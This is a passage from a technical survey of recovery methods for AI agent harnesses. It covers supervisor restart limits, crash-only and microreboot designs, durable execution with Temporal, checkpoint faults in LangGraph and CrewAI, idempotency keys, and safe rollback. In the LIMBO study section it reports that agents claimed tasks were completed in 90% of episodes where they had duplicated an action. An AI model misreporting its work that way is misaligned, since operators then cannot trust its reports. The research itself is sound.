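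If a supervisor itself restarts, it starts only the children in its original list and loses any it added while running. Agents often start helpers on demand, so the harness needs its own record of which helpers existed and what they were doing.

### Why time windows misfit agents

Restart intensity is designed to stop processes that crash in quick succession. A process that crashes at regular intervals exceeds the limit only if

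restarts allowed × time between crashes < period.

Crashes trigger the default limit of one restart in five seconds only if they are less than five seconds apart. An agent that works for 10 minutes before each failure never triggers it, so the agent restarts 144 times a day. If each attempt costs $4, that wastes $576 a day.

A longer period is only a partial remedy. To stop this agent after three restarts, the period has to exceed 30 minutes. For an agent that fails three hours after each start, it has to exceed nine hours. Over a long period, the supervisor also counts unrelated failures together. If it manages 100 agents and each fails once per thousand hours on average, there will be about 2.4 failures a day. With a limit of three restarts in 24 hours, the supervisor would stop all 100 agents on about 22% of days, even though they were failing at their usual rate.

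Similarly, the manual notes that with a limit of five restarts per hour, a single crash almost an hour after a short burst of five would make the supervisor give up, although the developer would probably regard it as a separate incident.

An agent therefore needs a limit for each task. The harness can count attempts and add up their cost in the task's record, outside the supervisor, so the count survives a restart at any level. With a limit of three attempts, the agent that fails every 10 minutes costs $12 in total.

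A supervisor should limit cost as well as the number of attempts. Three attempts that each fail after a few seconds may cost pennies, while three that each fail after a day could cost thousands of dollars. The attempt count should return to zero only after a separate check confirms that the agent has made progress. Kubernetes' rule of resetting the restart delay after ten minutes of running suits agents poorly, because an agent can run that long without making progress.

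*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) examined 70 agent systems and found that those that run the model in a simple loop commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts. Some kept retrying an approach that could not work, while others abandoned a good plan after a brief error.

### Why restarts work at all

Restarting a failed program can work even when it receives the same input. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray of the computer maker Tandem (not the Gray who proposed leases) argued that most faults in mature software are transient. Design reviews, tests and months of use remove the bugs that occur every time. The remaining bugs need rare conditions, such as a full disk or two events in an unlucky order, and those conditions have usually changed by the second attempt.

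Gray called the persistent faults Bohrbugs, after the solid Bohr model of the atom, and the elusive ones Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. To estimate how common each was, Gray examined the error logs of a printing service on several dozen Tandem systems. When one process of the service failed, a second process retried the operation, and the retry failed in only 1 of 132 cases.

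Gray also cites a study of an IBM operating system in which recovery routines kept the system running after 76% of the software faults they handled. If only 24% of faults stop the system, it stops about a quarter as often as it would without recovery.

Both samples came from software that had been in use for some time. New products differed, even at Tandem, where recurring problems in hardware or software that still had early bugs accounted for about a third of all reported system failures.

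In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed programs that can be stopped only by crashing them from outside and that always start by running their recovery code. The recovery code therefore runs regularly, whereas most programs run theirs only in rare emergencies. In an informal test, crashing and restarting a Windows XP computer took 48 seconds, compared with 61 for a normal restart, and no important data was lost.

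This design requires programs to keep all important data in separate stores, such as databases, that can themselves survive a crash. It also requires a time limit on every request between components, so that a hang becomes a failure the system can handle. Candea and Fox also recommend measuring a component's progress at the data stores, because a counter inside a faulty component is less reliable.

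In 2004, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Microreboot*, tested how much a small restart could save. They built an online auction site from components that they could restart individually, simulated 500 customers, and introduced three faults ten minutes apart. They then compared two ways to recover:

| | Restart the whole server program | Restart the faulty component |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | 19 seconds | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds |
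| Failed requests | 11,752 | 233 |

Restarting single components reduced failed requests by 98%, but the gain depends on the setup. In *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, Candea and Fox report a reduction of 65%.

A small restart did so little harm that the system could restart a component on weak evidence. On average, a full restart caused 3,917 failed requests and a small one 78, so fifty unnecessary small restarts would do about as much damage as one full restart. If the small restart did not help, the system restarted progressively larger parts, up to the operating system. It called a person if none of these restarts worked or if the same failure kept returning.

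The researchers introduced 26 kinds of fault, including deadlocks and endless loops. For 19 of them, the system needed at most a restart of individual components to serve customers again. When a fault had replaced a value with a plausible but wrong one, such as another user's ID, the restart restored service but left the incorrect data in place, so someone often had to repair the database by hand.

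### Restarting an agent

Agents fit these assumptions badly. Candea and Fox designed their method for services that handle many short requests, most of them safe to repeat, so a restart loses little. An agent may be hours into a single task, and some of its actions are not safe to repeat. Its most important data is its context, which may also contain the fault.

The harness can reload the old context after a restart or give the agent a clean one. Each choice works for different faults:

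| Cause of the failure | With the old context | With a clean context |
|---|---|---|
| The host machine failed | Works, and keeps the work | Works, but loses the work |
| The history grew too large for memory | Fails again | Works until the history grows again |
| The provider's filter rejected text in the history | Probably fails again | May work |
| The plan contains a false belief | Often repeats the mistake | May avoid it |
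| The task description is wrong | Fails again | Fails again |
| The account has no money left | Fails until someone pays | Fails until someone pays |

Gray noted a similar problem with two computers that execute the same instructions in lockstep. The second computer protects against a hardware fault in the first, but a software bug makes both fail in the same way. An agent restarted with its old context is less predictable, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and tools may return new results. But a false belief in that context still influences every new attempt.

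Restoring a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the supervisor knows where the error began. The researchers also listed the controls that could have both detected and corrected each fault. They listed saved states for only one run but listed a separate judge, which reads the evidence, for 70.

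Errors also tended to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In a ten-hour run with a saved state every hour, that would be after 1.8 hours. All nine states saved from the second hour onward would contain the error, so the supervisor would have to return to the first and discard nine hours of work.

The sample contains only failed runs, so it omits every run in which a restart fixed a brief fault and the agent then succeeded. It therefore can't show how often restarts help overall, but it does show that restarts are a weak remedy for agents that fail because of their own mistakes.

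A clean context works better if the new agent receives some of what the old one found. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* recommends loading the last saved state that passed a review, adding outside evidence of what went wrong, and giving the agent a narrower task. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven. A supervisor could pass on a failed test or an error message without the old agent's explanation of it.

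The new agent also needs a record of which actions the old one completed, so that it does not send the same payment twice. Workflow engines keep a log for this purpose.

### Restarting code that a model wrote

*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis et al., 2026) applies Erlang's model to small programs that a language model writes for homes, laboratories and factories. A user might request a program that turns on a lamp when a camera detects a person. The programs run for months, and a one_for_one supervisor restarts any that crash and reloads their saved data.

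Wactorz handles failures in three ways. If a program keeps crashing, the supervisor waits longer before each restart, from minutes at first to as long as an hour. It never stops retrying, because outages usually end and a program left stopped would stay down until someone noticed. If the code does not compile, Wactorz reports the failure to the user and does not restart the program, since the same code would fail every time. If the code runs but repeatedly causes errors, Wactorz sends the code and the error message to a language model for repair.

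In a demonstration, the user requested a program that counted people and divided the count by zero when it reached ten. The program failed three times in four seconds, the model rewrote it, and the count continued from ten to twelve. However, the repaired program no longer did the division the user had asked for. The researchers write that a repair "restores liveness, not intent". They tested one scenario and have not measured how often repairs succeed.

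Endless restarts make sense for a program like the person counter, which costs almost nothing to run. But if each attempt by an agent costs $4 in model calls, restarting it even once an hour would waste up to $96 a day.

### How many attempts to allow

Each failed retry makes it less likely that the fault is transient. Suppose, for illustration, that half of an agent's faults are transient, that a retry overcomes a transient fault 80% of the time, and that it never overcomes a persistent one. If s is the share of transient faults and r the chance that a retry overcomes one, then after k failed retries

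P(transient) = s(1 − r)^k / (s(1 − r)^k + 1 − s).

Multiplying this by r gives the chance that the next retry works. Dividing the $4 cost of an attempt by that chance gives the average spending per success at that stage:

| Failed retries so far | Probability that the fault is transient | Chance that the next retry works | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | $10 |
| 1 | 17% | 13% | $30 |
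| 2 | 4% | 3% | $130 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.6% | $630 |

If a finished task is worth $50, the first two retries are worthwhile and the third is not, which makes three attempts including the original. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* also uses a limit of three, but as a prototype setting, not a general rule.

The calculation assumes identical retries, but a harness can improve the odds by changing something each time. After a machine failure, it might first reload the old context. If that fails, it could start a clean context with the error report, and then call a person. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* similarly proposes a fixed order of responses. The model may diagnose the fault but not choose the response, and the system must try smaller remedies before replacing the plan.

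A fixed order of recovery steps prevents a confused agent from choosing endless retries, but it wastes attempts when the plan is clearly at fault. The harness could instead choose the first step using evidence that the agent does not control. It could retry with the old context if a machine was lost, but go straight to a new plan if the agent's work failed a test. An outage at the model provider should not use up attempts, because it is not evidence about the task. If it did, a ten-minute outage could use up the attempts of every agent in a fleet.

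When the attempts run out, Armstrong advises trying something simpler. If the browser agent keeps failing, an ordinary program could download the plain text of the pages. If that fails too, the planner could continue without the documentation and mark the result as incomplete. OTP's supervisor can only restart a child or give up, so developers have to write these alternatives themselves. At each simpler level, Armstrong emphasizes full service less and emphasizes preventing damage and recording the cause more, because the person who takes over will need that record.

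## Workflow timeouts and resuming without repeating actions

Workflow engines such as Temporal use **durable execution** to keep a restarted agent from repeating finished work. The engine stores the result of every completed step, so if a machine fails, another uses the stored results to continue from the same point.

### How durable execution works

A Temporal workflow has two kinds of code. The workflow code decides what happens next, and activities do the actual work, such as charging a card. According to Temporal, an activity goes through four stages:

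1. The workflow code requests the activity, for example "charge customer 17".
2. Temporal's server puts the activity in a queue.
3. A worker, which is a process that runs activities, takes it from the queue and runs it.
4. The worker reports the result to the server, and the workflow code continues.

The server also stores the result in the workflow's history. If the machine running the workflow code fails after the fortieth activity, another machine runs the same code from the beginning. Whenever the code requests an activity that has already finished, it immediately receives the stored result, so the first activity the new machine actually runs is the forty-first. This works only if the code requests the same activities in the same order every time. For example, it can't choose a branch by reading the clock directly, because the replay happens at a different time.

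A harness that called the model again during a replay would break this rule, because the reply might differ. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a replay tool for testing agents, notes that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness. The harness can instead treat each model call as an activity, so that a replay reads the old reply from the log. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response for this purpose. In *Chronicle*'s tests on six recorded failures, a full replay made no model calls and reproduced each run identically 20 times.

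| Durable execution | Agent |
|---|---|
| Workflow code | The harness's loop |
| Activity | One model call or tool call |
| Stored result | The model's reply or the tool's output |
| Replay | Rebuilding the agent's context from the log |

Suppose a machine fails after an agent has completed 120 steps, each taking 30 seconds and costing $0.10. Repeating them would take an hour and cost $12, and the agent might make different choices. Reading the 120 stored results instead takes seconds and restores the same context, including any mistakes in it.

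*LogAct* (2026) argues that agents don't fit durable workflows, which assume that the developer has laid out the steps in advance and written an undo for them. An agent instead chooses each step as it goes. This is less of a problem for replay than it seems, because the harness always repeats the same loop of calling the model and running the tool it chose, and the log records the model's choice like any other result. The missing undo is a bigger problem, because restoring the agent's context from the log doesn't reverse actions such as sending an email.

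### Steps that started but have no result

After a crash, the log may show that a step started but not whether it finished. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes how a desktop harness called Crewroom handles this:

1. Before it runs a tool call that can change something, the harness writes the call to the log.
2. It runs the tool.
3. It writes the result to the log before showing it to anyone.
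4. After a crash, it gives each call without a result a stand-in: "outcome unknown, check before repeating".

If the harness logged an action only after the tool had finished, a crash before the log write could leave no record of a completed payment, and the resumed agent would pay again. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that follows the same rule by storing a record of each action before anything the record authorizes leaves the process.

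Joshi built Crewroom and tested it without an outside reviewer. When tests killed the harness at various points, the log stayed readable and every call had exactly one result. But a call that had never started also received the label "outcome unknown", so the agent may look for a change that was never made. The log also may not survive a power failure, because the harness passes each entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk.

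### Checkpoints in LangGraph

LangGraph, the agent framework, saves checkpoints of the agent's state as it works through a graph of steps. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, wrote down six rules that a caller needs when a run stops and continues, and tested five frameworks against them. Most tests used ordinary Python functions instead of models, and a separate record counted how often each action took effect. LangGraph 1.2.9 gave these results:

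| Rule | Result for LangGraph |
|---|---|
| The run continues from the last recorded state | Held |
| No action takes effect twice | Held after a pause for approval, failed after a crash |
| Different answers to the same saved question lead to different outcomes | Failed |
| The framework refuses to save invalid state | Failed |
| One approval permits one action | Held for requests in sequence, failed for simultaneous ones |
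| Identical logs lead to identical recovery decisions | Held |

In the crash test, Khan let a task finish, waited until LangGraph had stored its result, and then killed the process. When a new process resumed the run, the task ran again, although according to LangGraph's documentation successful steps don't rerun. Khan did not test Temporal, but it is designed to return the stored result in this situation.

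If a person approves a payment and somebody later returns to the same saved question and answers no, LangGraph reuses the first answer and makes the payment again. This fault appeared in all 80 runs with two Claude models in place of the Python functions.

A different fault appeared when 16 processes resumed from one approval at the same moment. The action ran 16 times in every trial, with ten trials on each of two databases. LangGraph doesn't permanently record the approval as used until the step has finished, so a step that waits a minute for a model reply can run again if another process resumes it within that minute. Khan's repair marks the approval as used in a shared database before the step starts. In tests, it let one process through and refused the others.

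Other frameworks failed differently. CrewAI documents its checkpoint feature as resuming without repeating completed work, but a completed step ran again. The program's counter ended at the correct value because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the start, so the duplicate appeared only in Khan's separate record. Pydantic-graph avoided duplicates only because it couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step.

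These tests cover versions from July 2026 and show that the faults exist, but they don't measure how often users encounter them. They are still a good reason for a developer to kill a test run on purpose and count its effects from outside the framework before trusting the framework with payments.

### Temporal's four timeouts

An engine can resume a step only after it has noticed that the step failed. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* describes four time limits for this:

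| Timeout | What it limits | What it detects | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-to-start | The wait in the queue | Missing or overloaded workers | No limit |
| Start-to-close | A single attempt | A worker that crashed or got stuck during the attempt | Same as schedule-to-close |
| Schedule-to-close | All attempts together, including the pauses between them | An activity that keeps failing or takes too long overall | No limit |
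| Heartbeat | The time between two heartbeats | A crash or hang during a long attempt | Off |

Temporal rejects an activity unless the developer sets a start-to-close or schedule-to-close timeout. It can retry an activity after a start-to-close or heartbeat timeout, but not after a schedule-to-close timeout, because no time remains, or a schedule-to-start timeout, because the activity would only go back into the same queue.

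Without an overall limit, Temporal may retry a failing activity for up to ten years. Its sample settings allow 60 seconds per attempt and 500 seconds in total, enough for at most eight full attempts. Unlike an Erlang supervisor's restart limit, the overall limit applies to a single task, so failures in other tasks don't count towards it.

The start-to-close timeout has to be longer than the slowest healthy attempt. Temporal gives the example of an activity that takes from 5 minutes to 5 hours, which needs a timeout of more than 5 hours. If the worker crashes after one minute, Temporal doesn't detect the crash for almost 5 hours. With a heartbeat timeout of one minute, it detects the crash within about a minute and can start another attempt.

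A heartbeat can also carry a checkpoint. Suppose an activity converts 9,000 documents in 5 hours, and its worker crashes after 3 hours. Each heartbeat contains the number of documents finished so far, and the next attempt reads the last number that Temporal received and continues from there.

To save traffic, the worker sends only some of the heartbeats that the code records. With a one-minute timeout, it sends the latest one every 48 seconds. A crash can therefore lose up to 48 seconds of progress, and the new attempt may convert up to 24 documents a second time.

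| | 5-hour limit only | With a 1-minute heartbeat timeout and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Temporal notices | 5 hours | 3 hours 1 minute |
| Work that the next attempt repeats | 3 hours | Up to 48 seconds |
| Finish | 10 hours | About 5 hours 2 minutes |

A developer could run a whole agent as one activity in this way, but the history would contain only one result, at the end. Temporal also limits the size of a heartbeat, so the developer would have to store the agent's context elsewhere and put only a reference to it in the heartbeat. Making each model call and tool call its own activity avoids both problems and allows different timeouts, such as ten minutes for a model call and ten seconds for reading a file.

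AWS's *GENREL03-BP02 Implement timeout mechanisms on agentic workflows* recommends setting time limits for the whole workflow and for individual functions, and sending jobs that time out to a separate queue where someone can examine them.

### A timed-out step may still be running

When a timeout expires, Temporal records the failure and may schedule another attempt, but its server doesn't stop the code already running, so the old and new attempts can run at the same time. Most of Temporal's libraries try to cancel the old attempt about five seconds after a start-to-close or heartbeat timeout, but that attempt stops only if its code responds to the cancellation.

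In a 2024 forum thread, *Activity doesn't detect own timeout*, a developer posted a log of an activity that had a one-second limit but ran for three seconds. It finished a second after the workflow had failed. A reply explained that Java has no clean way to stop a thread, so the activity has to limit its own running time.

If the old attempt finishes late, Temporal discards its result. Any change the attempt made outside Temporal remains, unless the external service rejected the change because its fencing token was outdated. A customer's card may therefore be charged even though the workflow's history contains only a timeout.

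Harnesses can make the same mistake. In one of Joshi's tests, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and completed its change. Given this false report, the agent could well have run the command again.

### Lost requests, lost replies and late requests

Even if nothing is still running on the agent's side, a timeout doesn't show whether the action happened. Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer $500:

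| What happened | What the agent receives | Charges if it tries again |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | Timeout | 1 |
| The service charged the customer, but the network lost the reply | Timeout | 2 |
| The request is still on its way | Timeout | 2 |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 2 already, without another try |

Checking the customer's account before retrying solves the problem of a lost reply if the account data is up to date. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that the check may read a copy of the data that hasn't yet received the change. A request can also partly succeed, for instance when a service stores half of a batch and then fails.

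*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how agents handle such faults. Li, who works at Microsoft, built a test environment called LIMBO that simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. It deliberately introduces faults and records every action that takes effect.

Nine recent models worked on tasks such as billing several customers or announcing a software release. Some ran in a minimal loop and others in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI (a command-line coding agent), Hermes and Codex CLI. In nearly all of the 25,930 episodes, the instructions told the agent to perform every action exactly once. In the main experiment, agents created duplicates in the following shares of episodes:

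| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The service reported an error although the action had succeeded | 8% | 47% |
| The request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well after a lost reply because they almost always checked whether the request had gone through before retrying. If the request was still in transit, the check found nothing and the agent sent it again.

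Some agents waited before resending, but all 123 that waited at least a minute still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose search results lag. For example, the simulated mail service takes 120 seconds to show a sent message in search results. If the request takes effect after 90 seconds, the message doesn't appear until 210 seconds. If an agent times out after 30 seconds and waits another 120 seconds, it searches at 150 seconds, finds nothing, and sends the message again.

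Frontier models created fewer duplicates when a service offered no way to check (13%) than when they could look up the current state (28%). Without a check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened.

The choice of harness made little difference. With the same models, duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30% across the minimal loop and the three production harnesses. Automatic retries by a client library did more harm. When the library silently retried failed requests, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated requests before the model could check whether the action had already happened.

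In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate, so an operator who wants to find duplicates has to compare the agent's log with the service's records.

Because LIMBO caused the faults deliberately, these percentages don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in everyday use. They also depend on the instruction to act exactly once. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate after faults that a check could resolve rose from 12% to 22% across six models.

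### Why checking can't be enough

Better models would not remove the problem of late requests. Li proves this by comparing two situations that look identical to the agent:

1. In situation A, the network loses the request, so the action never happens. In situation B, the network only delays it.
2. In both, the agent receives a timeout, and every check shows that nothing has happened so far.
3. To finish the task in situation A, the agent has to send the request again at some point, say within ten minutes.
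4. In situation B, the agent has the same information during those ten minutes, so it sends the request again there too.
5. If the delay in B is longer than ten minutes, the original request then takes effect as well, and the action happens twice.

An agent that never resends avoids the duplicate but leaves the task unfinished in situation A. If the agent waits an hour before resending instead of ten minutes, a delay of more than an hour can still cause a duplicate.

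The proof does not apply if the delay has a known limit, but few services publish one. If every request takes effect within two minutes or not at all, and a check shows changes within another minute, the agent can wait three minutes and then trust the check.

An **idempotency key** lets an agent repeat a request without repeating the action. The agent or its harness attaches an identifier to the request, and the service stores this key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without acting again. The sender can therefore repeat the request until it receives a reply, which ensures that the action happens at least once, while the key ensures that it happens at most once, even if the original request arrives an hour late or the network delivers it twice. The service has to keep the key for as long as an old request might still arrive.

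Li compared waiting with keys on late requests, first with a fixed delay of 90 seconds and then with delays between 40 seconds and 2 hours:

| Method | Exactly-once success, fixed delay | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Average time per episode, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
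| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every request, with help from the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting did best when the delay was short and the wait exceeded it. With varying delays, even an hour was worse than using keys.

In the ordinary version of LIMBO, only two of the eleven kinds of request that are unsafe to repeat accept a key. When Li made all eleven accept keys, agents used them in 98% of episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across four models. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they tried again, in one case by adding "-retry1" to it. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key caused a duplicate.

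The harness should therefore create the key, store it in the log before the first attempt, and use it for every retry. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests deriving the key from the task's transaction ID. A key such as "run 812, step 41" stays the same when another machine replays the log, because the replay reaches the same step.

Many services don't accept keys, so a harness needs a rule for each kind of unfinished request:

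| Kind of request | What to do if the outcome is unknown |
|---|---|
| Reading data | Repeat it |
| Setting a fixed value, such as "ticket closed" | Repeat it, unless somebody may have changed the value since |
| A change with an idempotency key | Repeat it with the same key |
| A change without a key, but with a known maximum delay and a reliable check | Wait, check, and repeat it only if nothing happened |
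| Any other change | Ask a person, and report the outcome as uncertain |

Designers should be careful about which checks they have the harness announce to the model. In one of Li's conditions, the harness announced that it would run a check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then escalated to the operator less often and relied on the check, which couldn't detect late requests. Its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

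### Restored agents word their requests differently

Idempotency keys assume that a repeated request carries the old key, but an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint may create a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that transfers $500 to somebody called Bob:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The model writes a transfer request with a random reference number, and the bank sends the money.
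3. A malformed reply from another service crashes the agent.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint, which contains no trace of the transfer.
5. The model writes the request again with a different reference number. The bank treats it as a new transfer, and Bob now has $1,000.

An ordinary program usually repeats the same request when it resumes, because its code and saved values are the same. A model generates the request again, and small rounding differences in the graphics processors can change the wording even at temperature zero.

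Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All ten runs that returned to a checkpoint made a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. The sample is small, but the cause is clear. The checkpoint came before the model had chosen a reference number, so after returning to it the model chose a different one, and the bank accepted the second transfer.

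The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found at least 45 reports of related problems, covering all 12. CrewAI users described repeated emails, and users of the automation tool n8n described repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The reported problems have several causes, including bugs unrelated to checkpoints, and bug reports can't show how common a problem is.

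Durable execution prevents the duplicate transfer after a crash if the log already contains the model's request, because the replay reuses that request and its reference number instead of having the model write a new one. This doesn't work when the harness deliberately returns to a point before the request, for instance because the agent's plan was wrong.

For that case, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of every irreversible action and preserving it when the harness restores a checkpoint. When the restored agent makes a similar request, another model compares it with the log. If only details such as the reference number differ, the agent receives the recorded reply and no money moves. If the recipient or amount differs, the system blocks the request until someone confirms that it belongs to a new attempt. The researchers have not yet tested this proposal, and the comparing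 model could misjudge a request.

A simpler program could build the key from something that identifies what the payment is for, such as the invoice number, so that the key stays the same even if the wording changes. Recipient and amount alone are not enough, because a company may owe the same person $500 twice.

### Going back when later steps have used the result

Returning to an earlier point can help an agent whose plan has failed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose a checkpoint, restores both the context and the workspace files, and adds notes about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, agents succeeded more often this way than by continuing from the current state or starting over with notes.

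AgentRewind keeps the results of the steps before the checkpoint, so the agent doesn't repeat them. It doesn't reverse anything the agent did outside the workspace after the checkpoint, such as sending a message to another service.

A restored checkpoint can also conflict with work that the agent keeps. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that finds times when three people are free in one subtask and sends calendar invitations for one of those times in another. After sending the invitations, the assistant discovers that its calendar data was out of date. It can repeat only the search, but the invitations may be for a time that the new search doesn't return.

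Before restoring a checkpoint, DART checks which subtask failed, whether a completed subtask has already used its output, and whether going back would cross an irreversible action. If it finds no safe checkpoint, it blocks the local restore and repeats the whole task.

In a scheduling test that failed after the agent had submitted a form, repeating the whole task took 29 steps and about 35 seconds. DART resumed from a later safe checkpoint, repeated one step, and recovered in about a second. LangGraph's checkpoint restore failed in a comparable test. An audit of 47 recovery decisions found that all 35 restores DART allowed were safe and that it was right to block the other 12.

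DART requires people to define each subtask's inputs, outputs and irreversible effects in advance. This is practical for booking meetings, but much harder for an agent that writes its own shell commands. DART also reacts only to visible failures such as errors and timeouts, so something else has to discover that the calendar data was out of date. Repeating the whole task doesn't withdraw the old invitations, so the harness needs a record of them to cancel them before sending new ones.
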